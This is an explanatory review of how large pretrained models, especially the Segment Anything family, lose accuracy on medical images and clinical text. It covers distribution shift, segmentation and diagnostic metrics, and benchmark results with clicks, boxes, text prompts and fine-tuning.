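# How large pretrained models lose accuracy on medical images and clinical text

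## What counts as a robustness failure on medical data?

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and then used for many tasks, with or without further training. Stanford researchers popularized the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Examples include GPT-type language models, which process and produce text; Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images; and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Researchers have tried all of them on medical data, where they are often less accurate than their scores on general data suggest.

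Most pretraining needs no human labels. The model learns by filling in hidden parts of an image or text, or by matching pictures to their captions. A hospital can then use the model zero-shot, which means giving it a prompt (words, a click or a box) and using the output without any further training for the task. The hospital can also fine-tune the model by training it further on data from the task. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which requires far fewer computing resources.

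It was reasonable to expect these models to handle unfamiliar data well, because they are trained on so much data. The Stanford report called them a particularly promising approach to robustness. It also warned that broad pretraining may not help against shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no stable link to the disease.

### Scans, slides and notes

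Medical images come in several types, or modalities, that have little in common physically. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the main ones. An X-ray machine sends ionizing radiation through the body to produce a flat picture, and CT uses the same radiation to build a three-dimensional volume. MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves to show soft tissue in detail. Ultrasound uses high-frequency sound. PET follows a radioactive tracer to show how an organ is functioning. For a tissue slide, a laboratory cuts a thin section, stains it and scans it at several magnifications. The resulting file is so large that software has to cut it into tiles before a model can process it. Doctors also take images with ordinary light, such as close-ups of skin lesions (dermoscopy) and video from inside the gut (endoscopy).

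Clinical text is as varied as medical images. A radiology report gives the size, shape and location of anything abnormal, then a diagnosis and often a recommendation. Radiologists differ in their terms, their format and how much they write. Many reports also describe change since an earlier scan, so a model that receives only today's image lacks the information needed to interpret a phrase like "nodule unchanged". Notes from a ward or clinic are rougher. A doctor might write "58M, SOB x3d, hx CHF" for a 58-year-old man who has been short of breath for three days and has a history of heart failure.

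### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" to mean the consistency of a model's predictions under such shifts. These shifts can take quite different forms in medical data.

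A model may receive a new modality, as when one trained on photographs or chest X-rays is given an ultrasound image, or it may receive the same modality from a different hospital or scanner. For tissue slides, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol as differences between centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation in which the features that nine of ten pathology models computed from a slide were enough to predict its medical centre with 93–99% accuracy. For text, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) studies data pooled from institutions that differ in both their language and their share of positive cases. A model trained on such data can learn to treat a hospital's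 writing style as a sign of disease.

Patients can also differ from those in the training data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reviews a study in which a model detected the disease from handwriting and motor data with a balanced accuracy of about 82%, which fell to between roughly 38% and 65% when the test patients came from a language group left out of training. An image artefact is a more local disturbance, as when a metal implant causes streaks on a CT scan or a patient moves during an MRI. In text, the equivalent is changed wording, such as a typo, or "heart attack" where the training data mostly had "myocardial infarction".

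Statisticians classify shifts by which probabilities change, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual classes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because of a new scanner. In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, as it does between a cancer centre and a screening clinic. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, if doctors adopt a lower threshold for a diagnosis, the same scan now has a different correct answer.

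### How the scores work

Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to a structure. The two common scores for it, IoU (intersection over union) and Dice, measure how much the predicted outline overlaps one drawn by an expert. IoU divides the area the outlines share by the total area they cover together. Dice divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two outlines' areas. Both scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines).

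Take two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50. Together they cover 150 pixels, so IoU is 50/150 = 0.33. Dice is 100/200 = 0.50. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, give the conversion:

Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal, so a Dice of 0.50 in one paper represents the same overlap as an IoU of 0.33 in another. Both scores also depend on the size of the target. An outline that misses one pixel has an IoU of 0.75 on a four-pixel lesion but 0.9999 on a 10,000-pixel organ. *Metric Hub* (2026) warns of this effect, which accounts for some of the gap between organ and lesion scores.

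For yes-or-no diagnoses, plain accuracy is misleading when the disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). This model has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The lower end of the Parkinson's result above, 38%, is therefore worse than guessing if the task has two classes.

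AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends it partly because it is easy to interpret, since guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC depends only on the ranking. If a new scanner raises every patient's score without changing their order, the AUC stays the same, but the fixed cut-off that worked at the old hospital now flags far too many people.

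A change in how common the disease is can also look like a robustness failure, even when the model's error rates for ill and for healthy patients stay the same. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, 90% of its positive results are correct when half the patients are ill, but only 32% are correct at a screening clinic where 5% of patients are ill.

### Four comparisons that people confuse

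Papers report a "drop" on medical data for at least four different comparisons, and they answer different questions.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| General data against medical data | The model | The images or texts, the task, the reference answers |
| General model against medical specialist model | The test cases | The model and everything that went into it |
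| In-distribution test against external test | The model and the task | The source of the cases: patients, equipment, local habits |
| Clean input against altered input | The model, the case and the correct answer | One property of the input |

Comparing a model's scores on general and medical data shows a buyer whether its good general performance carries over, but not why the medical score is lower. Segment Anything may outline a dog better than a tumour because its training prepared it better for dogs, or because the tumour has no clear edge. Reinke and colleagues note that experts often disagree on where a structure ends, and this disagreement limits the Dice score any model can reach.

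Testing a general model and a medical model on the same cases removes the problem of unequal difficulty, but it measures which model is better, not which loses less accuracy. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Gemini-2.5-flash, a general Google model that newer versions have since replaced, had the best zero-shot accuracy at answering questions about clean medical images, 67.0%. It also had the largest drop when the researchers degraded the images, 36.1 points. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points.

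An in-distribution test uses held-out cases from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses cases from a hospital, scanner or dataset that contributed nothing to training. For a foundation model, training includes pretraining. For example, the pathology model Phikon was pretrained on slides from TCGA, a public cancer archive. The robustness benchmark PathoROB takes some of its slides from the same archive, so those slides are not external for Phikon.

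The size of the external drop varies enormously. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies, and performance fell by 6% on average, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Most of the externally tested studies date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures describe an older generation of networks and cannot stand in for foundation models. What they do establish is that one external result, good or bad, is weak evidence about the next hospital. (Why the in-distribution score gives so little warning is a question of its own.)

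Altering the input isolates a robustness failure with the tightest control, because the model, patient and correct answer stay the same and any change in the model's answer must come from the alteration. Cui and colleagues built 40 alterations, 12 general ones such as blur and noise and 28 that mimic artefacts of a particular imaging modality. They applied each at up to five strengths, set by how closely the altered image still resembled the original.

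A wrong answer counts as a robustness failure only if the altered input still contains the information needed to answer correctly. Missing a lesion doesn't count if the image is too blurred for anyone to see it. For text, another concern is whether the test is realistic. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 robustness studies of language models and judged that only 11 used scenarios a clinician could plausibly meet. Many of the others deliberately tried to trick the model. Failures under such attacks still count, but they may be rare on a hospital ward.

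### Harder cases, missing knowledge and fragility

A low score may reflect hard cases rather than a robustness failure. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* gave ten mock exams to 26 radiologists who had all recently passed the real one, and on average they passed four of the ten. Any model's result on those radiographs should be reported alongside the radiologists' result.

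A model may also get a question wrong because it lacks the knowledge. A language model that has never learned the treatment for a rare disease will get the question wrong however it is worded. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* first tested each model on unmodified questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical questions, and then altered only the ones that model had answered correctly. Errors on the altered questions are therefore not due to missing knowledge in the ordinary sense. Some may still be due to luck, since a model that guessed right once can guess wrong the next time. Asking the unmodified questions twice would show how much of the drop is luck.

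External tests don't allow such a clean pairing, because the patients are different. *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks* reports that its network had an AUC of 0.931 on the internal test and 0.857 on the external one. Two radiologists reached 0.799 and 0.749 on the external set, so the images were evidently not easy. The same radiologists' scores on the internal set would help show whether the network's AUC fell because the external images were harder or because the network is fragile. The external estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.782 to 0.931.

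Cases at a new site can also be easier. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model for eye tumours whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because the lesions there turned malignant at a different rate. An easier mix of patients may therefore offset a real failure and leave the external score steady.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to pull these apart. Write E(mix; link) for the model's average error when the cases come from a given mix and the link between features and diagnosis is that of a given hospital. Let P be the training hospital, Q the new one, and S the kinds of case that are common at both. Then:

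E(Q; Q) − E(P; P) = [E(S; P) − E(P; P)] + [E(S; Q) − E(S; P)] + [E(Q; Q) − E(S; Q)]

Suppose a model's error is 10% at the training hospital and 24% at a new one. On the kinds of cases both hospitals see, its error is 13% when scans relate to diagnoses as they do at the training hospital, and 15% when they relate as they do at the new one. Of the 14-point increase, 3 points come from a larger share of cases that the model already often got wrong at the training hospital, 2 from the changed relationship between scan and diagnosis, and 9 from cases that were rare or absent in training. To find the shared cases, the method trains a second model to tell the two hospitals' data apart and gives most weight to the cases that this second model cannot confidently assign to either hospital.

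The 3 points lost to harder cases are not a robustness failure, but the 2 points lost to a changed link and the 9 lost to unfamiliar cases may be. A changed link calls for new labels or better features, and unfamiliar cases call for more training examples. Some of the 9 points may come from cases that a specialist would also get wrong, and Cai and colleagues concede that the line between "harder" and "unfamiliar" is partly arbitrary. They tested the method on census records and satellite photographs, not on scans. An average can also mislead, since an overall loss of 2 points may be a loss of 20 points for one patient in ten. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore searches for the subgroups where the loss is concentrated, after a domain expert has set the minimum group size and loss that count.

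Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For another third, the evidence of robustness was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak support when nobody knows how those datasets relate to each other. Only 9.8% came with an evaluation on data from an external site.

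## How accurately does Segment Anything outline organs and lesions?

Segment Anything's accuracy on medical images depends heavily on how much the prompt reveals about where the target is. When researchers put a tight box around a tumour, the newest version, SAM 3, usually produces an outline with a Dice score above 80%. When the prompt is only a word such as "polyp" or "lesion", the same model often scores below 20%, and on some datasets it scores zero. (Most papers on these models write Dice as a percentage, so 80% is a Dice of 0.80.)

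### How the three versions work

Meta released the first Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023. Its image encoder, a large neural network, converts a picture into a grid of numerical features. Its prompt encoder converts the user's click or box into numerical features. A small third network, the mask decoder, combines the two sets of features and marks the pixels that belong to the object. The image encoder does most of the computing but runs only once per image, so a user can try several clicks quickly.

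A click is often ambiguous. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (Mazurowski, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a click on the dead tissue inside a brain tumour. The user may want that tissue, the whole tumour, the brain or the entire head. SAM therefore produces three candidate outlines, with a confidence score for each.

SAM learned from SA-1B, a dataset of 11 million images, mostly photographs of everyday scenes, with more than a billion outlines. Its makers built the dataset in three stages. Human annotators first clicked on objects and corrected the outlines that an early version of SAM produced. They then outlined objects for which the model had low confidence. Finally, the model outlined objects automatically from a grid of points across each image, and the makers kept the outlines that were stable and had high confidence scores. The outlines have no labels,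 so SAM learned where objects tend to end in photographs but not how to identify an organ such as the liver.

SAM 2 (2024) added support for video. It keeps features of earlier frames in memory, so a user can mark an object in one frame and the model will follow it through the rest. As a workaround for three-dimensional CT and MRI scans, medical researchers treat the slices as video frames. *SAM+D* (2026) explains that every version of SAM handles flat images, with time as the only possible extra dimension, so none of them processes a scan as a three-dimensional volume.

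SAM 3 (2025) added text prompts, so a user can type a short phrase and a text encoder and a detector will look for every object in the image that fits it. A component called the presence token estimates whether the image contains any such object. The user can also draw a box, either as a location prompt to outline the object inside it, or as an example prompt to find everything in the image that resembles that object.

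### The first SAM on 28 medical tasks

Mazurowski and colleagues posted their first results about two weeks after SAM's release. They ran the model zero-shot on 28 segmentation tasks from 19 datasets of X-ray, MRI, CT, ultrasound and PET images. With a single prompt, IoU ranged from 0.11 for spine MRI to 0.87 for hip X-ray. The model did well on clearly bounded structures such as the hip bones, and worse on targets such as brain tumours.

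The type of prompt also made a large difference. The average IoU was 0.46 with one click and 0.59 with one box around the largest part of the target. An organ can appear as several separate areas on one slice, as the liver often does on CT. Drawing a box around each area (up to three) raised the average IoU to 0.65, which corresponds to an average Dice of at most 79%.

Extra clicks helped much less than a box. The researchers simulated a user who clicks in the middle of each outline's largest error. SAM improved a little over the first two or three clicks and then hardly at all, except when a click pointed to a separate part of the target. Letting the user pick the best of the three candidate outlines helped more, raising the one-click average from 0.46 to 0.51.

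With one click, SAM was nevertheless clearly more accurate than three earlier click-based models. FocalClick, SimpleClick and RITM had average IoUs of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.13, and SAM beat all three on 24 of the 28 tasks. But the earlier models improved more with further clicks, and SimpleClick and RITM outperformed SAM from five clicks onwards.

These numbers describe a model that Meta has since replaced twice.

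### SAM 2 and SAM 3 with clicks and boxes

*Comparing SAM 2 and SAM 3 for Zero-Shot Segmentation* (Chakrabarty and Soni, 2025) tested both newer versions on 16 public datasets with 54 kinds of target, including organs, tumours and surgical instruments. Both researchers work at GE HealthCare, but they were not promoting a medical model of their own, so their comparison is a useful check on papers that were. They switched off SAM 3's text functions and prompted each model on only one slice or video frame. The table shows some of SAM 3's Dice scores on that first slice or frame.

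| Target | One click | Tight box |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle of the heart, MRI | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Inferior vena cava (a large vein), CT | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| Grasper (a surgical tool), endoscopy | 90.1% | 86.5% |
| Liver, CT | 52.9% | 82.0% |
| Pancreas, CT | 36.7% | 81.2% |
| Lung tumour, CT | 19.2% | 76.6% |
| Rear part of the hippocampus, MRI | 8.9% | 79.4% |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 3.9% | 65.1% |
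| Left carotid artery, ultrasound | 0.7% | 58.0% |

SAM 3 outlines the first three targets very accurately. It needs only one click to outline a heart chamber almost perfectly, without any fine-tuning on heart scans. One click is far from enough for the other targets. The liver's low score is surprising because the liver is one of the largest organs in the body. A likely reason is that the prompted slice is the first one in which the organ appears, so the click often lands on a small tip of it.

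SAM 3 outperforms SAM 2 mainly when prompted with clicks. For the bladder on MRI, one click gave 87.0% with SAM 3 and 13.4% with SAM 2. With a box, SAM 2 scored slightly higher, at 92.4% against 90.5%, and for most other targets the two models were within about five points of each other. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Chakrabarty and Soni (2026) again found SAM 3 consistently stronger with clicks and recommended it as the default for most medical work.

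The model can outline an organ well on the first slice and still do poorly on the whole organ, because it has to follow the organ through the remaining slices by itself. Given a box, SAM 3 scored 78.4% for the left adrenal gland on the first slice but 46.7% over the full scan. Even with the expert's exact outline for the first slice, it scored only 41.8% there. So the model's main difficulty with this small gland was tracking it from slice to slice.

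How researchers set up the tracking also affects the result. López Escoriza and Amargant Alvarez (2026), in *Automatic Segmentation of 3D CT scans with SAM2 using a zero-shot approach*, tested different prompts, memory settings and repeated passes on 500 CT scans, then ran the best combination on 2,500. SAM 2 produced coherent three-dimensional outlines without further training, but only when they structured the process carefully. They consider its main limitation to be that it has no built-in representation of volume.

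*More than Segmentation* (Dong et al., 2025) tested SAM 3 on images and video from robotic surgery. On still images, prompting the model with a box consistently gave more accurate outlines than a single click, as it had with the first SAM, but boxes did not reliably improve results on video.

The highest scores come from tests that supply a box on every slice. In *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images*, Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026) tested SAM 2 and SAM 3 on 13 datasets covering 11 types of lesion, with a tight box around every lesion on every slice. SAM 3's Dice ranged from 77.6% for a mixed set of brain tumour scans to 94.5% for polyps (growths on the lining of the gut). It beat SAM 2 on 10 of the 13 datasets, usually by a few points. Xu and colleagues describe these scores as the best the two models can do with tight boxes, and they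 concede that drawing boxes on every slice is not very practical in a clinic.

### What a box drawn from the true outline gives away

In nearly all of these tests, a program computed the box from the expert's outline, the same outline the model has to reproduce. Such a box indicates that a target is present, where it is, and exactly how wide and high it is. Boxes on every slice also mark where the lesion begins and ends along the length of the body. The model only has to trace the edge inside the box. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of many earlier medical SAM papers in *Medical SAM3*.

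A short calculation shows how much a box is worth. Suppose a lesion is an upright ellipse that touches all four sides of its box. It covers π/4, or 78.5%, of the box's area. Now take a program that never looks at the image and simply marks every pixel in the box. Its IoU is 0.785, and its Dice is:

2 × 0.785 / (1 + 0.785) = 0.88

Filling in the whole box around an ellipse gives a Dice score of 88%, higher than most of SAM 3's scores for tumours with tight boxes. Real lesions are less regular than an ellipse, so filling the box works less well on them. If a lesion takes up only half of its box, the score is 67%. SAM 3 is surely doing more than filling boxes, but a score in the 80s is weak evidence that it can recognize a tumour. It would help if papers reported the filled-box score next to the model's own.

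True boxes also distort comparisons with specialist models. In *MedSAM3*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave SAM 3 a word and a box for each image in PolypGen, a collection of polyp images. It scored 69.0%, the same as U-Net, a standard medical network they had trained on that dataset. But U-Net had a much harder task, because it received no box and had to find the polyp itself.

A box prompt is legitimate when somebody already knows where the target is. A doctor planning radiotherapy has usually located the tumour, and so has an annotator labelling scans to train another model. The main concern in these cases is how much accuracy SAM loses when the prompt is imperfect. *Learning from Noisy Prompts* (2026) offers some evidence from an unmodified SAM prompted with points from rough centre lines that clinicians had drawn. Merging the rough annotations into cleaner prompts raised Dice by 14.2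 points, while using more of the original point prompts barely helped.

Repeated treatment offers another realistic source of location information. Some of Xu and colleagues' patients had several MRI scans over a course of radiotherapy, and the researchers gave SAM 3 the previous scan with its tumour outline as additional input. Dice rose from 74.3% to 85.1% for brain tumours and from 76.3% to 84.2% for liver tumours, without any training. (The model also received an example box from the true outline in this test, so the absolute scores are still too optimistic.)

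### SAM 3 with words alone

A text prompt does not give the target's location, so it tests whether the model can both find the target and trace it. Text is also the most convenient kind of prompt, since nobody has to look at the scan first.

Jiang and colleagues tested the original SAM 3 this way, as the baseline for a medical version they had trained. They used one fixed term for each kind of target, based on the labels in each dataset. The average Dice was 54.0% on ten datasets and 11.9% on seven others. Scores ranged from 0.0% on two polyp datasets, CVC-Clinic and ETIS, to 86.2% on PAPILA, a set of photographs of the back of the eye.

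Jiang and colleagues call the first group internal and the second external based on their own model's training data. They had not trained the original SAM 3 on either group, so the gap between 54.0% and 11.9% must come from the images, the targets or the words, rather than from a move to unfamiliar hospitals. The two polyp sets explain only part of the gap, since the other five external datasets still average only 16.6%.

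A score of exactly zero across a whole dataset means that SAM 3 marked nothing, or marked the wrong place, in practically every image. If it had found the polyps but traced them badly, some of its outlines would have overlapped with the true ones. SAM 3 may not connect the word "polyp" with anything in an endoscopy image, in which case we can learn very little from the score about how well it can detect a polyp's edges.

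Other tests support this explanation. Liu and colleagues also got zero with the word "polyp" on Kvasir-SEG, another polyp dataset, but adding a box as an example raised the score to 76.7%. Xu and colleagues got 94.5% on the same dataset using boxes as location prompts. The two groups tested different selections of images, but neither had changed the model. SAM 3 can trace a polyp very well once something other than the word identifies it.

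Liu and colleagues found an even clearer case in microscope images of tissue. With the prompt "nuclei", SAM 3 scored 0% on the MoNuSeg dataset. With "cell", it scored 67.9%, slightly more than the best of three networks they had trained for the task (67.0%). On a second dataset of nuclei, the same change of word raised the score from 8.0% to 57.5%. The original model can match a specialist network without medical training or a box prompt, but only if the user chooses the right word.

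Some failures have causes other than vocabulary. When Liu and colleagues typed "liver" for abdominal CT scans, SAM 3 often outlined the lungs and missed almost all of the liver. It responded to the word but matched it to the wrong organ. The prompt "prostate" on MRI gave 61.1%, with reasonable outlines for some patients and severe failures for others, although the prostate has a clear anatomy and the term is hardly ambiguous.

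Xu and colleagues used an even less specific prompt, the single word "lesion", for ten datasets of CT and MRI scans. Dice was lowest for cancers that had spread to the brain (0.7%) and highest for lung tumours (62.4%). The average over the ten datasets was about 18% with the word and 86% with location boxes. (The paper gives two figures for kidney tumours, 8.7% in a table and 2.0% in the text, but the choice changes the average by less than a point.) Adding an example box to the word raised the average to 80%. A doctor would probably type something more precise than "lesion", which covers any abnormal tissue, so these scores may be lower than SAM 3's best with text.

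Some of these baselines deserve suspicion, because Jiang's and Liu's groups were each presenting a model meant to improve on SAM 3, and a weak baseline makes such a model look better. Jiang and colleagues don't list the terms they used or report trying others. A fairer test would try several synonyms for each target and report the best and worst results. Still, the general finding doesn't rest on one group's choices. Dong et al., who were benchmarking SAM 3 for surgery, prompted it with instrument names and also concluded that it lacks the specialist knowledge to make text prompts work well.

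Liu and colleagues note that SAM 3's pretraining data may have included some of the public datasets in their tests, which could have inflated its scores. If so, the model did badly with text prompts even on images it had been trained on.

### SAM 3 after medical fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned all of SAM 3's weights on 33 medical datasets, with about 77,000 images and 264,000 outlines, using only text prompts. The resulting model, Medical SAM3, was more accurate than the original SAM 3 on all 17 test datasets. Its average Dice, again with only text prompts, was 77.0% on the ten internal datasets and 73.9% on the seven external ones.

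Scores on the two polyp datasets rose from 0.0% to 87.9% and 86.1%. Neither dataset contributed to the fine-tuning, so both are external tests. However, the fine-tuning data included 3,710 images from three other polyp datasets, PolypGen, BKAI-IGH NeoPolyp and Kvasir-SEG. The next table shows the same check for all seven external datasets.

| External dataset | Target | Closest fine-tuning data | SAM 3 | Medical SAM3 |
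|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC-Clinic | Polyps | Three polyp datasets | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| ETIS | Polyps | Three polyp datasets | 0.0% | 86.1% |
| PH2 | Skin lesions | ISIC 2018, skin lesions | 18.4% | 92.7% |
| HC18 | Fetal head, ultrasound | PS-FH-AOP'23, fetal head | 23.9% | 92.6% |
| CHASE | Vessels of the retina | DRIVE, COph100 and RAVIR, retinal vessels | 17.9% | 62.6% |
| STARE | Vessels of the retina | DRIVE, COph100 and RAVIR, retinal vessels | 18.6% | 54.4% |
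| TN3K | Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | SegThy, thyroid gland and neck vessels | 4.2% | 40.8% |

For six of the seven datasets, the fine-tuning data contained the same kind of target from another source. The results are therefore good evidence that Medical SAM3 can outline learned targets in new collections of images, but much weaker evidence that it can outline targets it was never trained on. The exception is TN3K, where the model had its lowest score. It had trained on scans of the thyroid gland but, as far as the list of datasets shows, not on thyroid nodules. One dataset isn't enough to show that missing training data caused the low score, especially since the model also scored poorly on thin retinal vessels despite training on three related datasets.

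The internal and external data contain different targets, and polyps and fetal heads are much easier to outline than retinal vessels. The similar averages (77.0% and 73.9%) therefore don't measure how much accuracy the model loses at a new source.

Lighter training improved accuracy with text prompts much less. Liu and colleagues built MedSAM3, a different model from Medical SAM3, by training only SAM 3's detector on four datasets and keeping the image and text encoders fixed. With text prompts alone, it scored 14.4% on Kvasir-SEG, 26.7% on breast ultrasound and 56.9% on skin lesions. Adding a true box raised these scores to 88.3%, 77.7% and 90.6%. The detector evidently learned to trace these targets better but still often failed to find them from a word. The two papers don't show how much of Medical SAM3's advantage comes from retraining the encoders and how much from its far larger training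 set.

When data are scarce, training small modules added to a model can work better than full fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues had training scans from only 85 patients with cancers that had spread to the brain. They prompted the model with the word "lesion" and an example box. The original SAM 3 scored 77.3%. Full fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%, training only the detector lowered it to 76.4%, and training small added modules while keeping the original weights fixed raised it to 83.0%. The researchers suspect that full fine-tuning overfitted, meaning the model learned details of those 85 patients that don't apply to others. They also warn that fine-tuning can damage performance on other kinds of images.

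## Which properties of medical images make Segment Anything fail?

SAM most often fails on targets that look much like their surroundings and on targets with complicated outlines, especially dense, branching structures such as retinal blood vessels. The evidence for these two causes is stronger than the evidence for small target size or for the loss of depth when software cuts a scan into slices. Some of the lost accuracy comes from how researchers convert the scans and where they click to prompt the model, rather than from the images themselves.

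Huang, Yang and colleagues (*Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?*, 2023) measured five properties of 191,779 structures in medical images and correlated each property with the original SAM's Dice score. They used partial rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and show how closely two rankings agree after accounting for the other properties. The table gives the results for the largest version of the model.

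| Property of the target | One click | One box |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in brightness from the surroundings | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Complexity of the outline | −0.52 | −0.46 |
| Size | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Ratio of short side to long side | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Modality | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The last row is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that SAM handles different modalities consistently. They replaced each modality with a number, but modalities have no natural order, so a rank correlation with those numbers means little. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reviews tests by He et al., who did list modality among the factors that affect SAM's accuracy.

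The study also left out some very complicated shapes, including the branching airways of the lungs. The best evidence on such shapes comes from photographs and artificial images.

### Dense branching shapes

*Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Konz and colleagues, 2024) introduces two measures of how tree-like a target is. The first, contour pixel rate, is the share of the target's pixels that are fewer than five pixels from its edge. The rate is 15% for a solid square of 100 by 100 pixels, where only a four-pixel rim counts, and 100% for a blood vessel eight pixels wide, where every pixel counts.

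The second measure compares small and large windows. For a window in which a share p of the pixels belongs to the target, the Gini impurity is:

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

It is 0 if the window lies entirely inside or outside the target, and 0.5 if the target fills half of it. The researchers slide windows of 3×3 and 127×127 pixels over the image and calculate how much the impurity varies at each size, using the standard deviation σ:

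DoGD = σ(127×127) − σ(3×3)

In a dense tree, some small windows contain an edge and others don't, while the large windows all contain a similar mixture. Tree-like targets therefore have a low DoGD (difference of Gini impurity deviation). The paper's formula and plotted examples both show this, although several passages in the paper state the opposite.

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues cut connected pieces out of the outlines of retinal vessels and of roads in satellite images. They filled each piece with one random texture and the background with another, so that mainly the shape varied. The models did worse on more tree-like targets. Across six versions of SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM (a variant designed for thin structures), the average rank correlation with IoU was −0.92 for contour pixel rate and 0.84 for DoGD.

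They then used real photographs and realistic computer-generated images from three datasets: DIS, with finely detailed objects; MOSE, with cluttered video scenes; and iShape, with objects such as fences and branches. The average correlations were −0.79 and 0.53. These averages leave out iShape's antennas and wires, where the link was much weaker, which the researchers think is because these two classes cover too narrow a range of shapes. The correlations are probably stronger than they would be for single objects, because the researchers averaged over groups of five or twenty objects with similar IoU and tree-likeness.

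SAM typically marks too much, filling in the gaps between the branches as if the whole area were one textured object. If vessels cover 10% of an area and the model marks all of it, IoU is only 0.10 and Dice is only 0.18. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar error on real retinal images, where SAM 3 with a text prompt marked many areas that weren't vessels and had a Dice of 24.8% on the DRIVE dataset.

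Thin lines alone don't explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues redrew their artificial targets with every line nine pixels wide, and accuracy still mostly fell as the targets became more tree-like. Sparse thin structures also caused less overfilling than dense ones. The researchers think this is because SAM's encoder divides an image into square patches, and in a dense tree almost every patch contains edges and very little interior. Two other results fit this explanation. The encoder's attention maps, which show how it combines information from different patches, were more fragmented for tree-like objects. When the researchers shrank an object so that fewer patches covered it, its contour pixel rate rose and SAM's accuracy usually fell.

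### HQ-SAM, fine-tuning and other models

HQ-SAM was only slightly more accurate on tree-like objects than the other versions. On the artificial images, the correlation between contour pixel rate and IoU was −0.92 for its larger model, compared with −0.93 for the original SAM. HQ-SAM adds small trained parts to SAM and leaves the original encoder and decoder unchanged, so it may inherit the problem.

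Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned SAM on images from DIS. Average IoU rose, but the model still did worse on more tree-like objects, even among the 1,024 images it had just trained on. Choosing the most tree-like images for training worked slightly worse than choosing at random. The researchers conclude that the limitation is fundamental, but this experiment doesn't establish that, because they trained only the mask decoder and attribute the problem to the encoder. When Jiang and colleagues retrained all of SAM 3's weights on medical images, Dice on DRIVE rose from 24.8% to 55.8%, still far below the model's scores for polyps or fetal heads.

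Two networks outside the SAM family, IS-Net (trained on DIS) and one trained on iShape, lost much less accuracy on tree-like objects than SAM did. But IS-Net's rank correlation between contour pixel rate and IoU was −0.61, not far from the SAM family's average of −0.69 on the same dataset. These findings are compatible because a rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Tree-like objects seem to be somewhat harder for every model and much harder for SAM. The other networks had trained on the datasets used in the test, so it isn't clear whether their design or their training helped.

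Dense vessels also remain difficult for models made for them. *ReG-SAM* (2026), which presents a SAM-based model for outlining vessels, describes retinal photographs and two kinds of vessel scan as the most challenging modalities because they show many thin branches.

### Low contrast

Zhang and colleagues measure contrast by texture as well as brightness. They use the first layer of a standard image-recognition network, which responds to edges and simple patterns, to compute features inside the target and in a narrow band just outside it. They then train a simple classifier to tell the features of the two regions apart. The target's textural separability is the classifier's accuracy on held-out pixels. Accuracy little better than guessing means that the target's texture is hard to distinguish from its surroundings.

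To test the effect of how much an object's texture stands out from its surroundings, researchers took 484 objects from ordinary photographs and repainted the pictures with random textures at eight strengths. As the repainting got stronger, the objects stood out less and SAM's IoU fell. SAM was more accurate when the researchers also distorted the objects' shapes, apparently because the distortion made their texture stand out more. This suggests that SAM depends more on differences in texture than on familiar shapes.

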